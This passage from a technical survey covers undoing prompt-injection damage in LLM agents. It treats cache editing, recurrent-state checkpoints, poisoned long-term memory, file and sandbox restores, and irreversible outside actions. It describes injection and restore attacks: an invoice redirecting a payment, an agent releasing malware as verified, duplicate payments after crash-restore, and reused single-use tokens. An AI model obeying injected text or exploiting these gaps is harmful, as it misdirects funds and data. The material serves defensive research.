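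The edit also saved no time. In Ramesh's timings it took 25.1 seconds, compared with 24.9 seconds for a full rebuild of the modified model and 0.7 seconds for a full rebuild of the ordinary one. He points out that his program recalculates every gate, even those the deletion doesn't affect, so a better program could be faster. The gate also made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity by 1.9% at 4 billion parameters and 11.7% at 12 billion. On these results, an operator would do better to rebuild. The labels are still worth copying, since a record of which tokens came from which source makes any kind of deletion easier.

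### Suppressing instructions

*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) edits the cache for a different purpose: to make the model treat a document as information and never as a source of instructions, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The method therefore doesn't have to find the injected text, but it needs to know where the document begins and ends.

It looks for individual numbers in the cached vectors that push the model towards obeying the document. For a number $h$ at a given place in the key or value vector, the score is

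$$h \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial h}\bigl(p_{\text{poisoned}} - p_{\text{clean}}\bigr),$$

where the two probabilities are those of the first token of a response that obeys the injected instruction and of one that answers the user. A high score means that the number favours obedience. The method takes the highest-scoring places, up to 0.5% of the total, leaves out those that the model also needs for a correct answer, and sets them to zero for every token of the document. Eight example prompts are enough to choose them.

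On questions about Wikipedia passages, this reduced the share of responses that followed an injected instruction from 28% to 7% for Llama-3-8B, and from 10% to under 1% for Phi-3.5-mini. On a harder set of questions, Llama-3-8B's share fell from 69% to 15%. Answer quality hardly changed.

None of this removes the injected text. Its entries stay in the cache, slightly altered, and the model can still use the information in them. Wang and colleagues intend this, because the model needs to be able to draw on the document. But the line in the invoice is harmful even as information, because a model that ignored every instruction in the document could still conclude that the payee is B. The method's timing also doesn't suit a rollback. It masks the document's entries before the model processes what follows, so that the later entries are computed from the masked version. Masking them after an alarm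 would leave the suffix unchanged.

### An interface for editing a cache

*Leyline* (2026) describes how a program can request an edit to the cache. A coding agent that no longer needs a long tool result sends the server the span to replace and a short replacement, which the server splices into the cache. The server rotates the later keys to their new positions instead of prefilling the suffix again. Leyline runs on the serving engine SGLang, with prompts of about 17,000 tokens.

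This splice suits an agent removing a log file that it has finished with. The later cache entries still reflect the log, but the log was accurate, and having read it may even help the agent. If the text was malicious, the same splice deletes it, adds a few words and shifts the later entries, which still reflect the malicious text. An operator could use the interface to mark the text to delete, provided that the server then recomputed everything after it.

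Spliced caches also create a risk for other conversations. A content-addressed cache is safe because the entries stored under a given text are the ones that text would produce. If a server splices out the invoice and files the result under the shortened text, a later request with exactly that text would receive entries computed with the invoice present. That request could even be the company's own attempt at a clean rebuild. This risk follows from how such caches work, and nobody has reported it as an attack. The safe rule is to keep an edited cache private to its session and never store it where a lookup by text can find it. The same applies to KVEraser's output, which matches no text.

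### Which later turns to keep

Even the exact method recomputes the suffix from its existing text, some of which may come from the attack. The experiments in this section mostly avoid this problem. In the KVEraser tests, the suffix consisted of documents, tool descriptions and past dialogue that existed before anyone inserted the malicious text. In Ramesh's 96 conversations, the later exchanges came from independent sources. A real agent writes much of its suffix itself after reading the malicious text, so deleting that text may not remove its influence. Yao and colleagues' agent similarly kept acting on a withdrawn preference through its own summary.

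So the company has to go through $S$ turn by turn before it recomputes anything. In the ten-turn conversation, it deletes the invoice and the response to it at turn 4. The summary at turn 6 and the draft record at turn 8 mention the new account, so it deletes them too. The user's request for a Friday payment at turn 7 can stay. The tax code at turn 5 can stay only if it didn't come from the invoice. The user's approval at turn 9 was for the deleted draft, so the company should ask again.

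This preserves only a date and perhaps a tax code, which hardly justifies the effort compared with going back to the end of turn 3. Keeping the later text makes more sense for the day of reconciliations, where most of the 20,000 tokens might be bank statements and ledgers that the agent fetched from the company's own systems. The invoice did not affect what those records contain, so the company can keep them, recompute their cache entries, and have the model write its conclusions again. It should first check whether the invoice affected which records the agent fetched. If the agent believed the supplier had moved to a new account, it might have looked up that account's history and skipped the old one's, and nothing in the remaining text would show that those statements were missing.

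## Models with recurrent or sliding-window memory

Cutting a cache back to token 150 works only if every layer of the model stores a separate entry for each token and keeps it. Many current open models do this in only some of their layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 24 such layers and 69 recurrent ones, according to LMSYS (2026), which develops the SGLang engine. A recurrent layer compresses all the text so far into one fixed-size block of numbers. Other models, such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, have sliding-window layers, which keep entries only for the most recent tokens. Both designs save memory in long conversations, but an operator generally needs a snapshot or a rebuild to roll either back.

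### Sliding windows

Suppose some layers of the payments company's model have a 512-token window. When the check flags the proposal at token 800, those layers hold the entries for tokens 289 to 800. To continue from token 150, they need entries 1 to 150, which no longer exist. If the window were 1,024 tokens, all 800 entries would remain and truncation would work. An operator can therefore rely on truncation only while the whole conversation fits in the window.

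A bad cut here loses clean text but keeps none of the attack. The sliding-window layers have no entries for the policy, but the model's other layers still do, so the replies may look normal.

The document also continues to influence the model after it leaves the window. By token 1,200, the window starts at token 689, after the end of the document. But the model computed the proposal's entries while the document was still in the window, and the ordinary layers still hold the document's entries.

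### Recurrent state

Kimi K3's recurrent layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI first released in Kimi Linear, a smaller model with 48 billion parameters. Ramesh gives the update for one head as

$$M_t = M_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - \hat{v}_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad \hat{v}_t = M_{t-1}D_t k_t.$$

The matrix $M_t$ is the layer's memory after token $t$, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value. The layer first shrinks each column of the matrix by its own decay factor, a number between 0 and 1 from the diagonal matrix $D_t$. It then multiplies the result by the new key, which gives $\hat{v}_t$, the value that the memory associates with that key. Finally, it writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference between $v_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ back to the memory. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives an equivalent rule and shows that this rule becomes Gated DeltaNet,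 which Qwen3.5 uses, when the whole matrix has a single decay factor.

An example with single numbers shows why a token's contribution can't be cut out of the memory. Suppose the key is 1, the new value is 4, and the decay factor and write share are both one half. If the memory holds 2, it decays to 1, which is 3 short of the new value, so the layer adds 1.5 and ends at 2.5. If the memory holds 6, it decays to 3, and the layer adds only 0.5. The amount a token writes depends on what the memory already holds, and the final number doesn't show how much came from each token.

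In principle a program could run the update backwards. Collecting terms gives

$$M_t = M_{t-1}A_t + b_t, \quad\text{with}\quad b_t = \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top} \quad\text{and}\quad A_t = D_t - \beta_t\,(D_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top},$$

so $M_{t-1} = (M_t - b_t)A_t^{-1}$. The program would need to have saved every token's inputs, and each backward step would enlarge the rounding errors by as much as the forward step shrank the memory. With a decay factor of 0.99, going back 650 tokens multiplies an error by almost 700. With a factor of 0.9, it multiplies the error by more than $10^{29}$.

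A simple check for a stale cache compares the number of cache entries with the number of tokens in the transcript. This check is also unreliable for a model with fixed-size memory, because the recurrent state is the same size after 150 tokens as after 800. If a program cut only the ordinary layers back to 150 entries, the count would match the transcript, but the recurrent layers would still hold information from the document. The program therefore has to save the token position with each copy of the recurrent state.

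### How serving software keeps restore points

The llama.cpp server saves context checkpoints. As of August 2026, Debian's manual page for *llama-server* lists defaults of at most 32 checkpoints per slot and at least 8,192 tokens between them. With these defaults, the 800-token payment conversation would have at most one checkpoint, probably not at token 150. The operator can set `--checkpoint-min-step` to 0 to remove the minimum spacing. For sliding-window models, the option `--swa-full` keeps a full-size cache, which uses more memory but means truncation can work again. The option doesn't help with recurrent layers.

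Restoring a hybrid model, which has both kinds of layer, takes two steps. The code in Docs.rs' *rig-llama-cpp 0.1.4*, a library built on llama.cpp, works out how much text the new request shares with the old one. It then loads the latest checkpoint within the shared text to restore the recurrent or sliding-window state, and trims the ordinary entries to match. According to a comment in the code, a later checkpoint shouldn't be used because its state would include text that the new prompt doesn't share. In the payment example, a checkpoint from token 700 would bring back the whole document.

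If there is no suitable checkpoint, the server processes the entire request again, which is slow but safe because it rebuilds the memory. In a log posted by ddh0 (2025), a new request of 4,084 tokens matched the first 872 tokens in the cache, but the server reprocessed everything "due to lack of cache data". The Python library llama-cpp-python now always reprocesses the whole request for recurrent and hybrid models when someone edits the earlier history, as avion23 (2026) explains in *clear prompt for recurrent / hybrid models when only a partial prefix matches*.

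Large serving engines look up recurrent states by the request's tokens, as they do with ordinary cache blocks. According to vLLM's preview of its Kimi K3 support (2026), the engine can resume only from a state saved at the exact end of the shared text. Saving a state after every small block would take too much memory. By SGLang's figures, Kimi K3's recurrent state takes about 54 MB per request on each graphics card, as much as ordinary cache entries for 2,000 tokens. vLLM used to save states only at the ends of large blocks, so it might have nothing to reuse between two requests with almost the same prompt. Its new design can also save a state partway through a block, labelled with a hash of all the text up to that point.

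SGLang keeps one tree of token sequences for all layer types. According to LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), the server follows the tree as far as the request matches, then resumes from the last point that every layer type can use. Ordinary layers need entries for the whole path, sliding-window layers need an unbroken run of recent entries, and recurrent layers need a state saved at exactly that point. If the payment request matches up to token 150 but the last saved recurrent state is from token 100, the server reuses 100 tokens and recomputes the other 50.

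A recurrent layer overwrites its state in place, so both engines copy a saved state before a new request extends it. A company that writes its own rollback code has to do the same, or the document will already have changed the snapshot by the time the alarm goes off.

These lookups are safe only if each saved state matches its label. *Fix Mamba prefix caching corruption with chunked prefill* (Josephasafg, 2026) reports that when vLLM split a long prompt at points that didn't line up with its blocks, it could save an incomplete state and give wrong output to later requests that reused it. The bug affected one caching mode for Mamba models, another recurrent family. This proposed fix was closed without being merged. An operator who gets strange output after a clean rollback on such a model could turn off prefix caching and try again.

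### Subtracting a saved difference

Restoring a snapshot from before the document is enough if the company discards all later text. If it wants to keep that text, it could try saving what the document added to the recurrent state and subtracting it afterwards. Ramesh worked out when this succeeds.

Let $M^+$ be the state when a conversation includes the text to be deleted, and let $M^-$ be the never-stored state, which the same conversation would produce without that text. Ramesh calls the difference immediately after the text, $\Delta_\tau = M_\tau^+ - M_\tau^-$, the receipt. Later tokens change this difference, so the program has to carry the receipt forward through the same updates before subtracting it.

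How difficult this is depends on the update rule. If a layer only added new material to its memory, the receipt would never change. If it also let old material decay, the program could scale each channel of the receipt by that channel's total decay. Kimi's rule also mixes channels. Ramesh gives an example with two channels, decay factors of one half, a write share of one half and the key $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. One update turns the receipt $(1, 0)$ into $(3/8, -1/8)$. Scaling can't turn the zero into $-1/8$, so the program has to apply the full matrices $A_t$.

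Even this is usually not enough, because the later tokens themselves behave differently in the two runs. Their words are the same, but the model computes their keys, values, decay factors and write shares from vectors that earlier text has influenced. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1}A_t^+ + F_t, \qquad F_t = M_{t-1}^-(A_t^+ - A_t^-) + (b_t^+ - b_t^-).$$

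The term $F_t$, which Ramesh calls forcing, is the new difference that token $t$ creates. Applying the formula repeatedly up to the last token $T$ gives

$$\Delta_T = \Delta_\tau\, A_{\tau+1}^+\cdots A_T^+ \;+\; \sum_{s=\tau+1}^{T} F_s\, A_{s+1}^+\cdots A_T^+ .$$

The first term is the receipt after the program has carried it forward. Subtracting this term gives the never-stored state if and only if the second term, the accumulated forcing, is zero.

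Ramesh's scalar example has one later token. Just after the deleted text, the state is 2 in the run with the text and 1 in the run without it, so the receipt is 1. The later token leaves the old state unchanged in both runs ($A^+ = A^- = 1$), but it adds 1 in the run with the text and 0 in the run without it. The final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the receipt from 3 leaves 2, which is 1 too high because the later token added 1 only as a result of the model having read the deleted text.

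Subtraction may still work when the later updates differ, because individual forcing terms may cancel. Checking whether they cancel requires the clean run.

In practice the terms did not cancel. Ramesh tested 24 combinations of record and context in Kimi Linear. Immediately after the record, the recurrent states of the two runs differed by 30.8% of the clean state's size (the median across layers and combinations). After another 4,096 tokens the difference had fallen to 4.5%, and subtracting the carried-forward receipt reduced it only to 4.4%. Subtracting the original receipt unchanged instead raised it from 4.5% to 27.5%. The calculation itself was correct, because in a separate test with identical later inputs for both runs, the carried-forward receipt matched the difference to within one part in 100,000.

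Subtraction didn't save time or storage either. Carrying the receipt forward took 9.4 milliseconds per token, while processing the text again took 1.32. The saved inputs took up 481 KiB per token, so after 88 tokens they filled as much space as a complete snapshot of the recurrent state (41.4 MiB). A better implementation might narrow the gap, but the result would still be inexact.

### Asking for the deleted record

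Ramesh then compared several deletion methods on 40 synthetic conversations about topics like shipping and warehouse records, and used another 40 for calibration. Each conversation contained one record to delete and three to keep, followed by 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text. Every record had its own code. Kimi Linear has 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers, and the masking method hid the entries for the record to be deleted only in the attention layers.

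| Method | Gave the deleted code (of 40) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 | 1.000 |
| Instruction to forget the record | 33 | 1.000 |
| Subtract the carried-forward receipt | 40 | 1.000 |
| Mask the attention entries | 0 | 0.740 |
| Mask and subtract | 0 | 0.519 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay the later text | 0 | 0.500 |

The AUC comes from a different kind of attack, in which the attacker already suspects a particular code and can see the probabilities the model assigns. The attacker checks the probability of that code after each of three fixed prompts and averages the results into a score. A high score suggests that the model has read the record.

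AUC (area under the curve) is the same kind of score as in the Gemma 3 memory test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, each edited conversation is paired with each conversation that never contained the record, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the edited one scores higher, with ties counting as half. For example, if the edited conversations score −1 and −3 and the others score −2 and −4, the edited one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

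With 40 conversations of each kind there are 1,600 pairs, and after masking, the edited conversation scored higher in about 1,184 of them, an AUC of about 0.74 (95% interval 0.695 to 0.809). The attacker had to supply the right code themselves, so this result doesn't mean they could recover 74% of the codes. With a fixed cut-off for the score, they identified only 12 of the 40 masked conversations and wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 clean ones.

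Masking removed most, but not all, of the record's effect. Without any deletion, the average log-probability of the code was 3.24 nats per token above its clean value. Masking reduced the excess to 0.49 nats per token, which still makes each token of the code about 1.6 times as likely as it should be, and a four-token code about seven times as likely.

Editing the recurrent layers alone did even less to stop the model from repeating a record. In one example, Ramesh set all the recurrent matrices to zero, and the model still gave a hospital ward code, with a probability of 0.881 for its first token. The attention layers still had the entries for that code. Rolling back a hybrid model therefore requires restoring both kinds of memory to the same point.

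### Checkpoint replay

Replay does this by restoring a complete state from before the record and reprocessing the later text without it. In all 80 conversations, including the calibration set, every number Ramesh compared matched a separate run without the record. The model also gave all 120 correct answers about the records it was supposed to keep, as it did with the other methods.

The cost depends on how often the operator saves the recurrent state. Ramesh measured this on a Mac Studio with a conversation of 128 records, deleting records at nine different positions:

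| Recurrent states saved | Storage | Average time to process the later text |
|---|---|---|
| At every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| At every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s |
| At every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s |

The last three times are estimates based on the measured ones. A full rebuild took 6.77 seconds, so keeping only the oldest state saved no time. For most operators, saving a state every 16 records looks like a good compromise, because it uses about a fourteenth of the storage and adds only 0.4 seconds on average. If the operator also saves a state just before each outside document, rolling back to that point requires no replay.

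The storage figures leave out the attention layers. These layers need no extra copies as long as the live cache is intact, because the operator can truncate that cache as usual.

Replay worked on other recurrent models too. Ramesh deleted 32 records from Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, each with a short and a long continuation, and replay matched the clean run in all 64 cases. Subtraction left more than half of the record's effect on the three recurrent layers he examined. He also tested three smaller models with different update rules, Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7, after writing down what the theory predicted for each. The predictions held, and again only replay reached the clean state. In Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, subtraction typically removed too much, making the deleted information less likely than in a model that had never read it.

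### Facts and instructions

Ramesh deleted factual records that contained no instructions. Replay should work equally well for instructions, because processing the same tokens in the same way from the same state gives the same result, whatever the deleted text said. The masking results are less likely to carry over to instructions. An instruction might leave a stronger or weaker trace in the recurrent layers than a code does, and an attacker could tailor one to those layers. The candidate-scoring attack was also simple and used fixed questions, so 0.740 is not an upper limit on what someone could detect.

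It is also unknown how often a leftover recurrent state would redirect a payment. Zhang and Yang's experiments on stale caches measured changed actions, but only in models with an ordinary KV cache.

Replay also kept every later message as recorded. Ramesh gives the example of an assistant that has to forget a temporary password quoted in a later message. If that message stays in the transcript, the model reads the password again during replay.

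## What rollback of the model leaves untouched

Suppose the payments company's check runs only once a day, and the payment to B goes out before anyone sees the flag. While the invoice was in its context, the agent saved a note to its long-term memory: "This supplier has moved. Pay the account on its latest invoice." The company rolls the model back correctly. It cuts the transcript back to the policy and the task, and rebuilds the cache from those 150 tokens. The next morning the agent starts on another bill from the same supplier, loads its notes and proposes to pay B again.

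The cache matches the transcript this time. The application itself put the note in the served request, and the model processed it like any other text. An attacker's influence can persist in several places outside the model:

| Place | What is still there | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The note about the new account | Restore or repair the memory |
| Files | A supplier list that the agent changed | Restore the files |
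| Compacted summary | A sentence naming B as the payee | Go back to the uncompacted messages |
| Another agent's context | A message saying that the supplier has moved | Roll back that agent too |
| Credentials | A used approval, or a password the agent gave away | Cancel them |
| The outside world | The payment, and an email confirming it | Ask for the money back and send a correction |

### Notes in long-term memory

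An agent's long-term memory is usually a set of text notes or a database. The application searches it for relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. Planting a false entry there, called memory poisoning, can affect conversations that begin weeks later. *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers planted false entries using only ordinary queries.

The company could delete the note, but the agent may have written other notes based on it. Erasing the whole memory would also erase everything useful in it. If the company has an earlier version of the memory, it could restore that instead.

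In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026; not the Su who built capsules) built a system that saves a copy of the whole memory after every write. After a rollback, the agent can read only the restored version. They tested this by giving an agent an entire long conversation, rolling its memory back, and asking questions as if the later part had never happened. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers after the rollback scored 36.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Searching the full memory for relevant entries scored 28.9%. Leaving the memory unchanged and telling the model to answer as if it had been rolled back scored 2.3%.

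ChronoMem also accepts plain-language requests, such as "undo the update about the supplier", but these are much less reliable. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, its first choice was the right version only 20.5% of the time. On a second benchmark, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's table but 39.4% in its text. ChronoMem then drops the versions after the one it chose, so a wrong choice could lose good notes and be awkward to reverse. An operator who knows when the document arrived should give the version number instead, which restores that exact copy.

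Restoring even the right version discards every good note written after it was saved. If the agent has since learned about forty other suppliers, it has to learn about them again.

### Removing only what came from the bad source

Uyar's method tries to keep the good notes. The agent's software never overwrites a stored item, and each item records which earlier items it came from. These records make up a provenance log, which lets the operator trace any note back to its sources or follow any source forward to everything derived from it. Once someone has identified a bad source, the recovery works like this:

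1. Follow the log forward from the source and revoke every note or summary derived from it.
2. Find the writes that used revoked material, and run them again with that material left out or replaced by a clean version.
3. If a write can't safely run again on its own, fall back to a coarse rollback, which returns to a checkpoint and reruns everything after it.

In the payment example, suppose the agent has written a weekly summary from its notes on all forty-one suppliers. When the company marks the invoice as bad, the software revokes the note about B and the summary, then writes a new summary from the other forty notes. Deleting only the invoice would have left the note and the old summary in place.

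Uyar shows that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the bad source if all influence between conversations passes through logged items, the log is complete, the list of suspected sources includes every bad one, and rerunning the same input gives the same result.

The main test used eight chains of tasks, each with four sessions. The agent read a malicious file in the first session and did ordinary work in the second. After the recovery, the third session checked whether the attack still worked, and the fourth asked about a legitimate fact from earlier. Uyar ran each chain with two kinds of memory (separate notes and a single rolling summary) and two styles of attack, which gave 32 histories and 192 runs across six methods. These are the results for the more explicit attacks:

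| Method | Attack still works | Correct on the earlier fact | Model calls, separate notes | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Erase all memory | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without rerunning | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Coarse rollback | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The counts include only calls made after someone detected the attack. Doing nothing took eight calls, presumably for the two remaining sessions, so selective replay added one and coarse rollback added nine. Selective replay had no advantage with a rolling summary, because a single summary mixes everything together and the method fell back to coarse rollback every time.

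Those runs used a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. Uyar then tried two of the chains three times each with a real model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and separate notes. The attack worked in all six runs without recovery and in none with selective replay. With selective replay, the model also answered every question about the earlier fact correctly. In one chain, a malicious file contained an instruction to consult a restricted document whenever someone asked about reimbursement. The repair revoked four items and reran two writes, and the agent still remembered the genuine daily meal limit for contractors.

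These tests are small and assume that the operator already knows the bad source, usually a single file. In practice, identifying that source is often the hardest part. If the company marks the delivery note when the invoice was the bad source, the software will rebuild the memory from the invoice. Marking too many documents is safer than marking too few, but it means more reruns. The tests also provide little evidence about subtler attacks, because those rarely lasted into the third session even without recovery.

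### Files, running programs and other agents

Agents also change files, and rolling back files is separate from rolling back the conversation. For example, Anthropic's file checkpointing for agents built on Claude backs up a file before the agent changes it with one of three editing tools. A later rewind restores those files and deletes any that the tools created, but it leaves the conversation as it was. If the payments agent used an editing tool to put B's account number in the supplier list, the rewind would restore the list, but the invoice would still be in the model's context.

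The rewind generally doesn't undo changes made by shell commands (instructions to the operating system), unless an editing tool had also changed the same file in the main conversation. With one exception, it doesn't track edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). It also skips certain files, such as symbolic links, and reports how many it skipped, so an operator should check that number. An attacker could exploit these gaps by injecting text that asks for a shell command instead of an edit.

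Restoring the files without also restoring the conversation can itself be dangerous. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Safe to Resume?* with Hermes, a general-purpose agent. Malicious instructions had the agent remove malware from a software project, run a security check on the cleaned files, and then hit an error. The user then restored the files from before the clean-up. This brought back the malware, but the agent still had the passing result, so it released the infected version as verified. The attacker never tampered with the checkpoint or the security check.

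Wu and colleagues then restored a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs, using five agent systems. In 67% of the runs, the checkpoint left out internal state that mattered to the task. This was a broad test, since they counted any state that could alter the outcome if changed. But they also built attacks on a sample of 30 of their confirmed recovery failures, using malicious instructions as in the Hermes case, and all 30 attacks worked.

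A more complete approach is to save the agent's sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which it runs commands. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that monitors the operating system and, after each turn, saves only the files and running programs that have changed. In tests on command-line tasks with one crash each, restoring the chat history alone gave a correct result in 8–13% of tasks, compared with 28–42% for restoring the chat and the files, and 100% for Crab. Up to 87% of turns needed no new checkpoint, and the tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without a crash.

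Crab monitors the operating system because an agent's tool calls don't show enough. Shell commands made up about 60% of the calls in the recorded tasks, and the text of most commands didn't show whether they would change anything. The tests covered crashes, where the latest restore point is best. After an attack, the company would instead have to choose a version from before the document arrived.

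Restoring a sandbox doesn't affect agents that run elsewhere. If the payments agent told a reporting agent that the supplier had moved, that message is still in the reporting agent's transcript and cache. The company has to return the reporting agent to a point before it received the message, and do the same for any agent that the reporting agent passed the claim to. It helps to log which agent told what to whom, much as Uyar logs the sources of notes. Rolling back too widely is also a risk. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a complaint from users of Cursor, a programming tool, that undoing one agent's changes also undid the work of unrelated agents.

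If the company has to edit a compacted summary because it can't restore the uncompacted messages, it should also check that the summary still includes the payment policy. According to Zhang and Yang, Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026) found that compaction can drop rules that should have been kept.

### A payment that has already gone out

Restoring every agent, file and note doesn't bring back money that has already been sent. Distributed-systems engineers call this the output-commit problem, which Zheng and colleagues trace to papers going back to 1985. A system that recovers by returning to a checkpoint can undo messages between its own parts, because it can restore both the sender and the receiver. But a cash machine can't take back banknotes that a customer has already pocketed. So before the system releases output to the outside world, it has to make sure it will never return to a state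 from before that output.

For crashes, a log can provide that assurance. Before making a payment, the system saves enough information to reconstruct its state up to that point. If it crashes afterwards, it recovers to a state in which it has already paid. A suspected compromise is harder because the company wants to go back past the payment. The only complete solution is to hold each payment until a check has passed. The company did this in the original example, so its rollback had nothing outside the system to undo. However, holding payments causes delay and only helps with problems the check can catch.

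Many applications make a payment and record it in two separate steps. If the program fails after paying but before recording, it will pay again when it restarts. If it records the payment first and then fails, it will never pay. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and recording first in 93. They placed the failure at the worst possible moment, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

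Only 40 of the 1,735 benchmark runs left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. Most of the tasks involved local files and databases, so a payments agent would probably have this problem more often.

### The same payment with a new reference number

Payment services usually guard against duplicates with a reference number. If the same number arrives twice, the service pays once and returns the earlier result. This works for an ordinary program, which can save the number and send the identical request again. A restored language model writes the request again and may give it a different number, even at temperature zero, because rounding can change the text. If it does, the service receives two valid requests with different numbers and pays both.

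Zheng and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send \$500 to Bob. The agent pays him and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, generates a new reference number and pays Bob another \$500. Bob can repeat this, and each payment looks normal in the bank's records.

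They tested the attack with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. The test was small and used only one model, and a real bank may also check for duplicates in other ways, such as by amount and recipient. But Wu and colleagues produced a similar result in LangGraph, where one user approval led to two payments. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once.

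The payments company can avoid the problem by having its own code generate the reference number from something stable, such as the invoice number. A second payment for the same invoice then carries the same reference, whatever the model writes.

After an attack, though, the second payment may be the correct one. If the first payment went to B, the restored agent reads the policy, finds an unpaid invoice and pays A. The bank has no reason to treat this as a duplicate, so the company has paid the invoice twice, to different people. It may owe A the money anyway, but someone should decide whether to pay A before trying to recover the money from B. The restored agent can't make that decision because it has no record of the payment to B, so the company needs to keep that record outside the state it rolls back.

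### Approvals and credentials

A rollback can also restore permissions that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token that authorizes a deletion. An employee lets the agent delete the data, then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of having used it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data.

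Whether a used token works again depends on the service that receives it. A service that checks only that the token is genuine accepted it in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected it every time. Two trials are very few, but the service's rules largely determine the result. The paper also cites a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database.

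Rolling back a model can leave behind a working credential that no one is tracking. Suppose an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key, and the company rolls the agent back before it records the key. The agent asks again and receives a second key, but the first still works. If injected text persuaded the agent to send someone a password, the company has to change that password, because rolling back doesn't make it secret again.

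An outside service can also keep the agent's account selection after a rollback. Wu and colleagues tested this with Cline, a coding agent, and a mail service that applied each command to the currently selected mailbox. The agent was setting up a forwarding rule on a test mailbox and then switched to a real one for a read-only check. After a malicious tool caused an error, the user rolled the task back to the point where the forwarding rule was still pending. The agent issued the command again, but the real mailbox was still selected, so real emails began going to someone else. Naming the mailbox in each command would have been safer.

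### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change from one run to the next, such as times and reference numbers, and concentrate on those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

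- If the new call means the same as the old one, the agent receives the old reply and the call doesn't run again. This is a replay.
- If the call is different, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The action can go ahead only as an explicit fork, meaning a new branch of the history with its own identifier.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence informs the agent before it tries.

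In the payment example, a second attempt to pay B the same amount would return the earlier confirmation without sending more money. A payment to A would be blocked until someone approved a fork, giving the company a chance to notice that it had already paid B. Both responses are useful, but the replay rule suits crashes better than attacks because it treats the logged payment as legitimate. The restored agent could read the confirmation as evidence that B is the right payee. After an attack, the company should mark the payment as disputed and show the log entry to a person instead of the model.

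ACRFence is so far only a design. The experiments tested the attacks but not the defence, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a similar repair, built into the component that saves checkpoints.

### Undoing outside actions

Some actions on outside systems can be undone by a reasonable opposite action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to roll back remote services along with local files and programs. Its prototype handles SQL databases. Before each change, it saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the change touched. To roll back, it reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. It blocks any call it couldn't reverse. In the paper's tests, this slowed tasks by 1–3%, though the method assumes that nobody else is changing the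 same data.

Under that rule, the payments agent couldn't have paid B, but it couldn't pay anyone else either. The company can ask its bank to recall a payment, but B may already have withdrawn the money. Similarly, sending a correction doesn't unsend the original email. A workable compromise is to let the agent make reversible changes on its own and require a person's approval for the rest.

Planarian also keeps the agent's conversation after a rollback and adds a description of what happened, so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context but likewise passes on information from previous attempts. This helps after an honest mistake, but after an injection the retained material could include the attacker's claim. The company should therefore restore the transcript and cache as well, and replace any automatic account of the failure with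 its own fixed message.

### Later work that depends on the undone part

Companies often want to undo one part of a task and keep the rest. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a scheduling assistant that first finds times when three people are free, then picks one and sends the invitations. If the list of free times turns out to be wrong, the software can easily restore the first part and run it again. But the invitations have already gone out, and the time they give may not be on the new list.

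DART checks for this before it restores anything. It identifies the part that failed and looks for the latest safe checkpoint within it. It rejects a checkpoint if later work has already used the output that the rollback would undo and has finished, or if the rollback would cross an action that the developer has marked as irreversible. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and all of these decisions were correct. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that was unsafe 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of producing no failures in 35 recoveries. In one scheduling test, LangGraph's checkpoint restore failed and DART succeeded.

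DART relies on people to define the parts of the task and mark the irreversible actions in advance, so it suits fixed procedures better than open-ended work. It also starts from a visible failure, such as an error or a refused action. When the payment check flags B, the failure appears in the payment step, but the cause is in the earlier step that read the invoice. DART could therefore restore a checkpoint that is consistent with all the later work but still contains the invoice.

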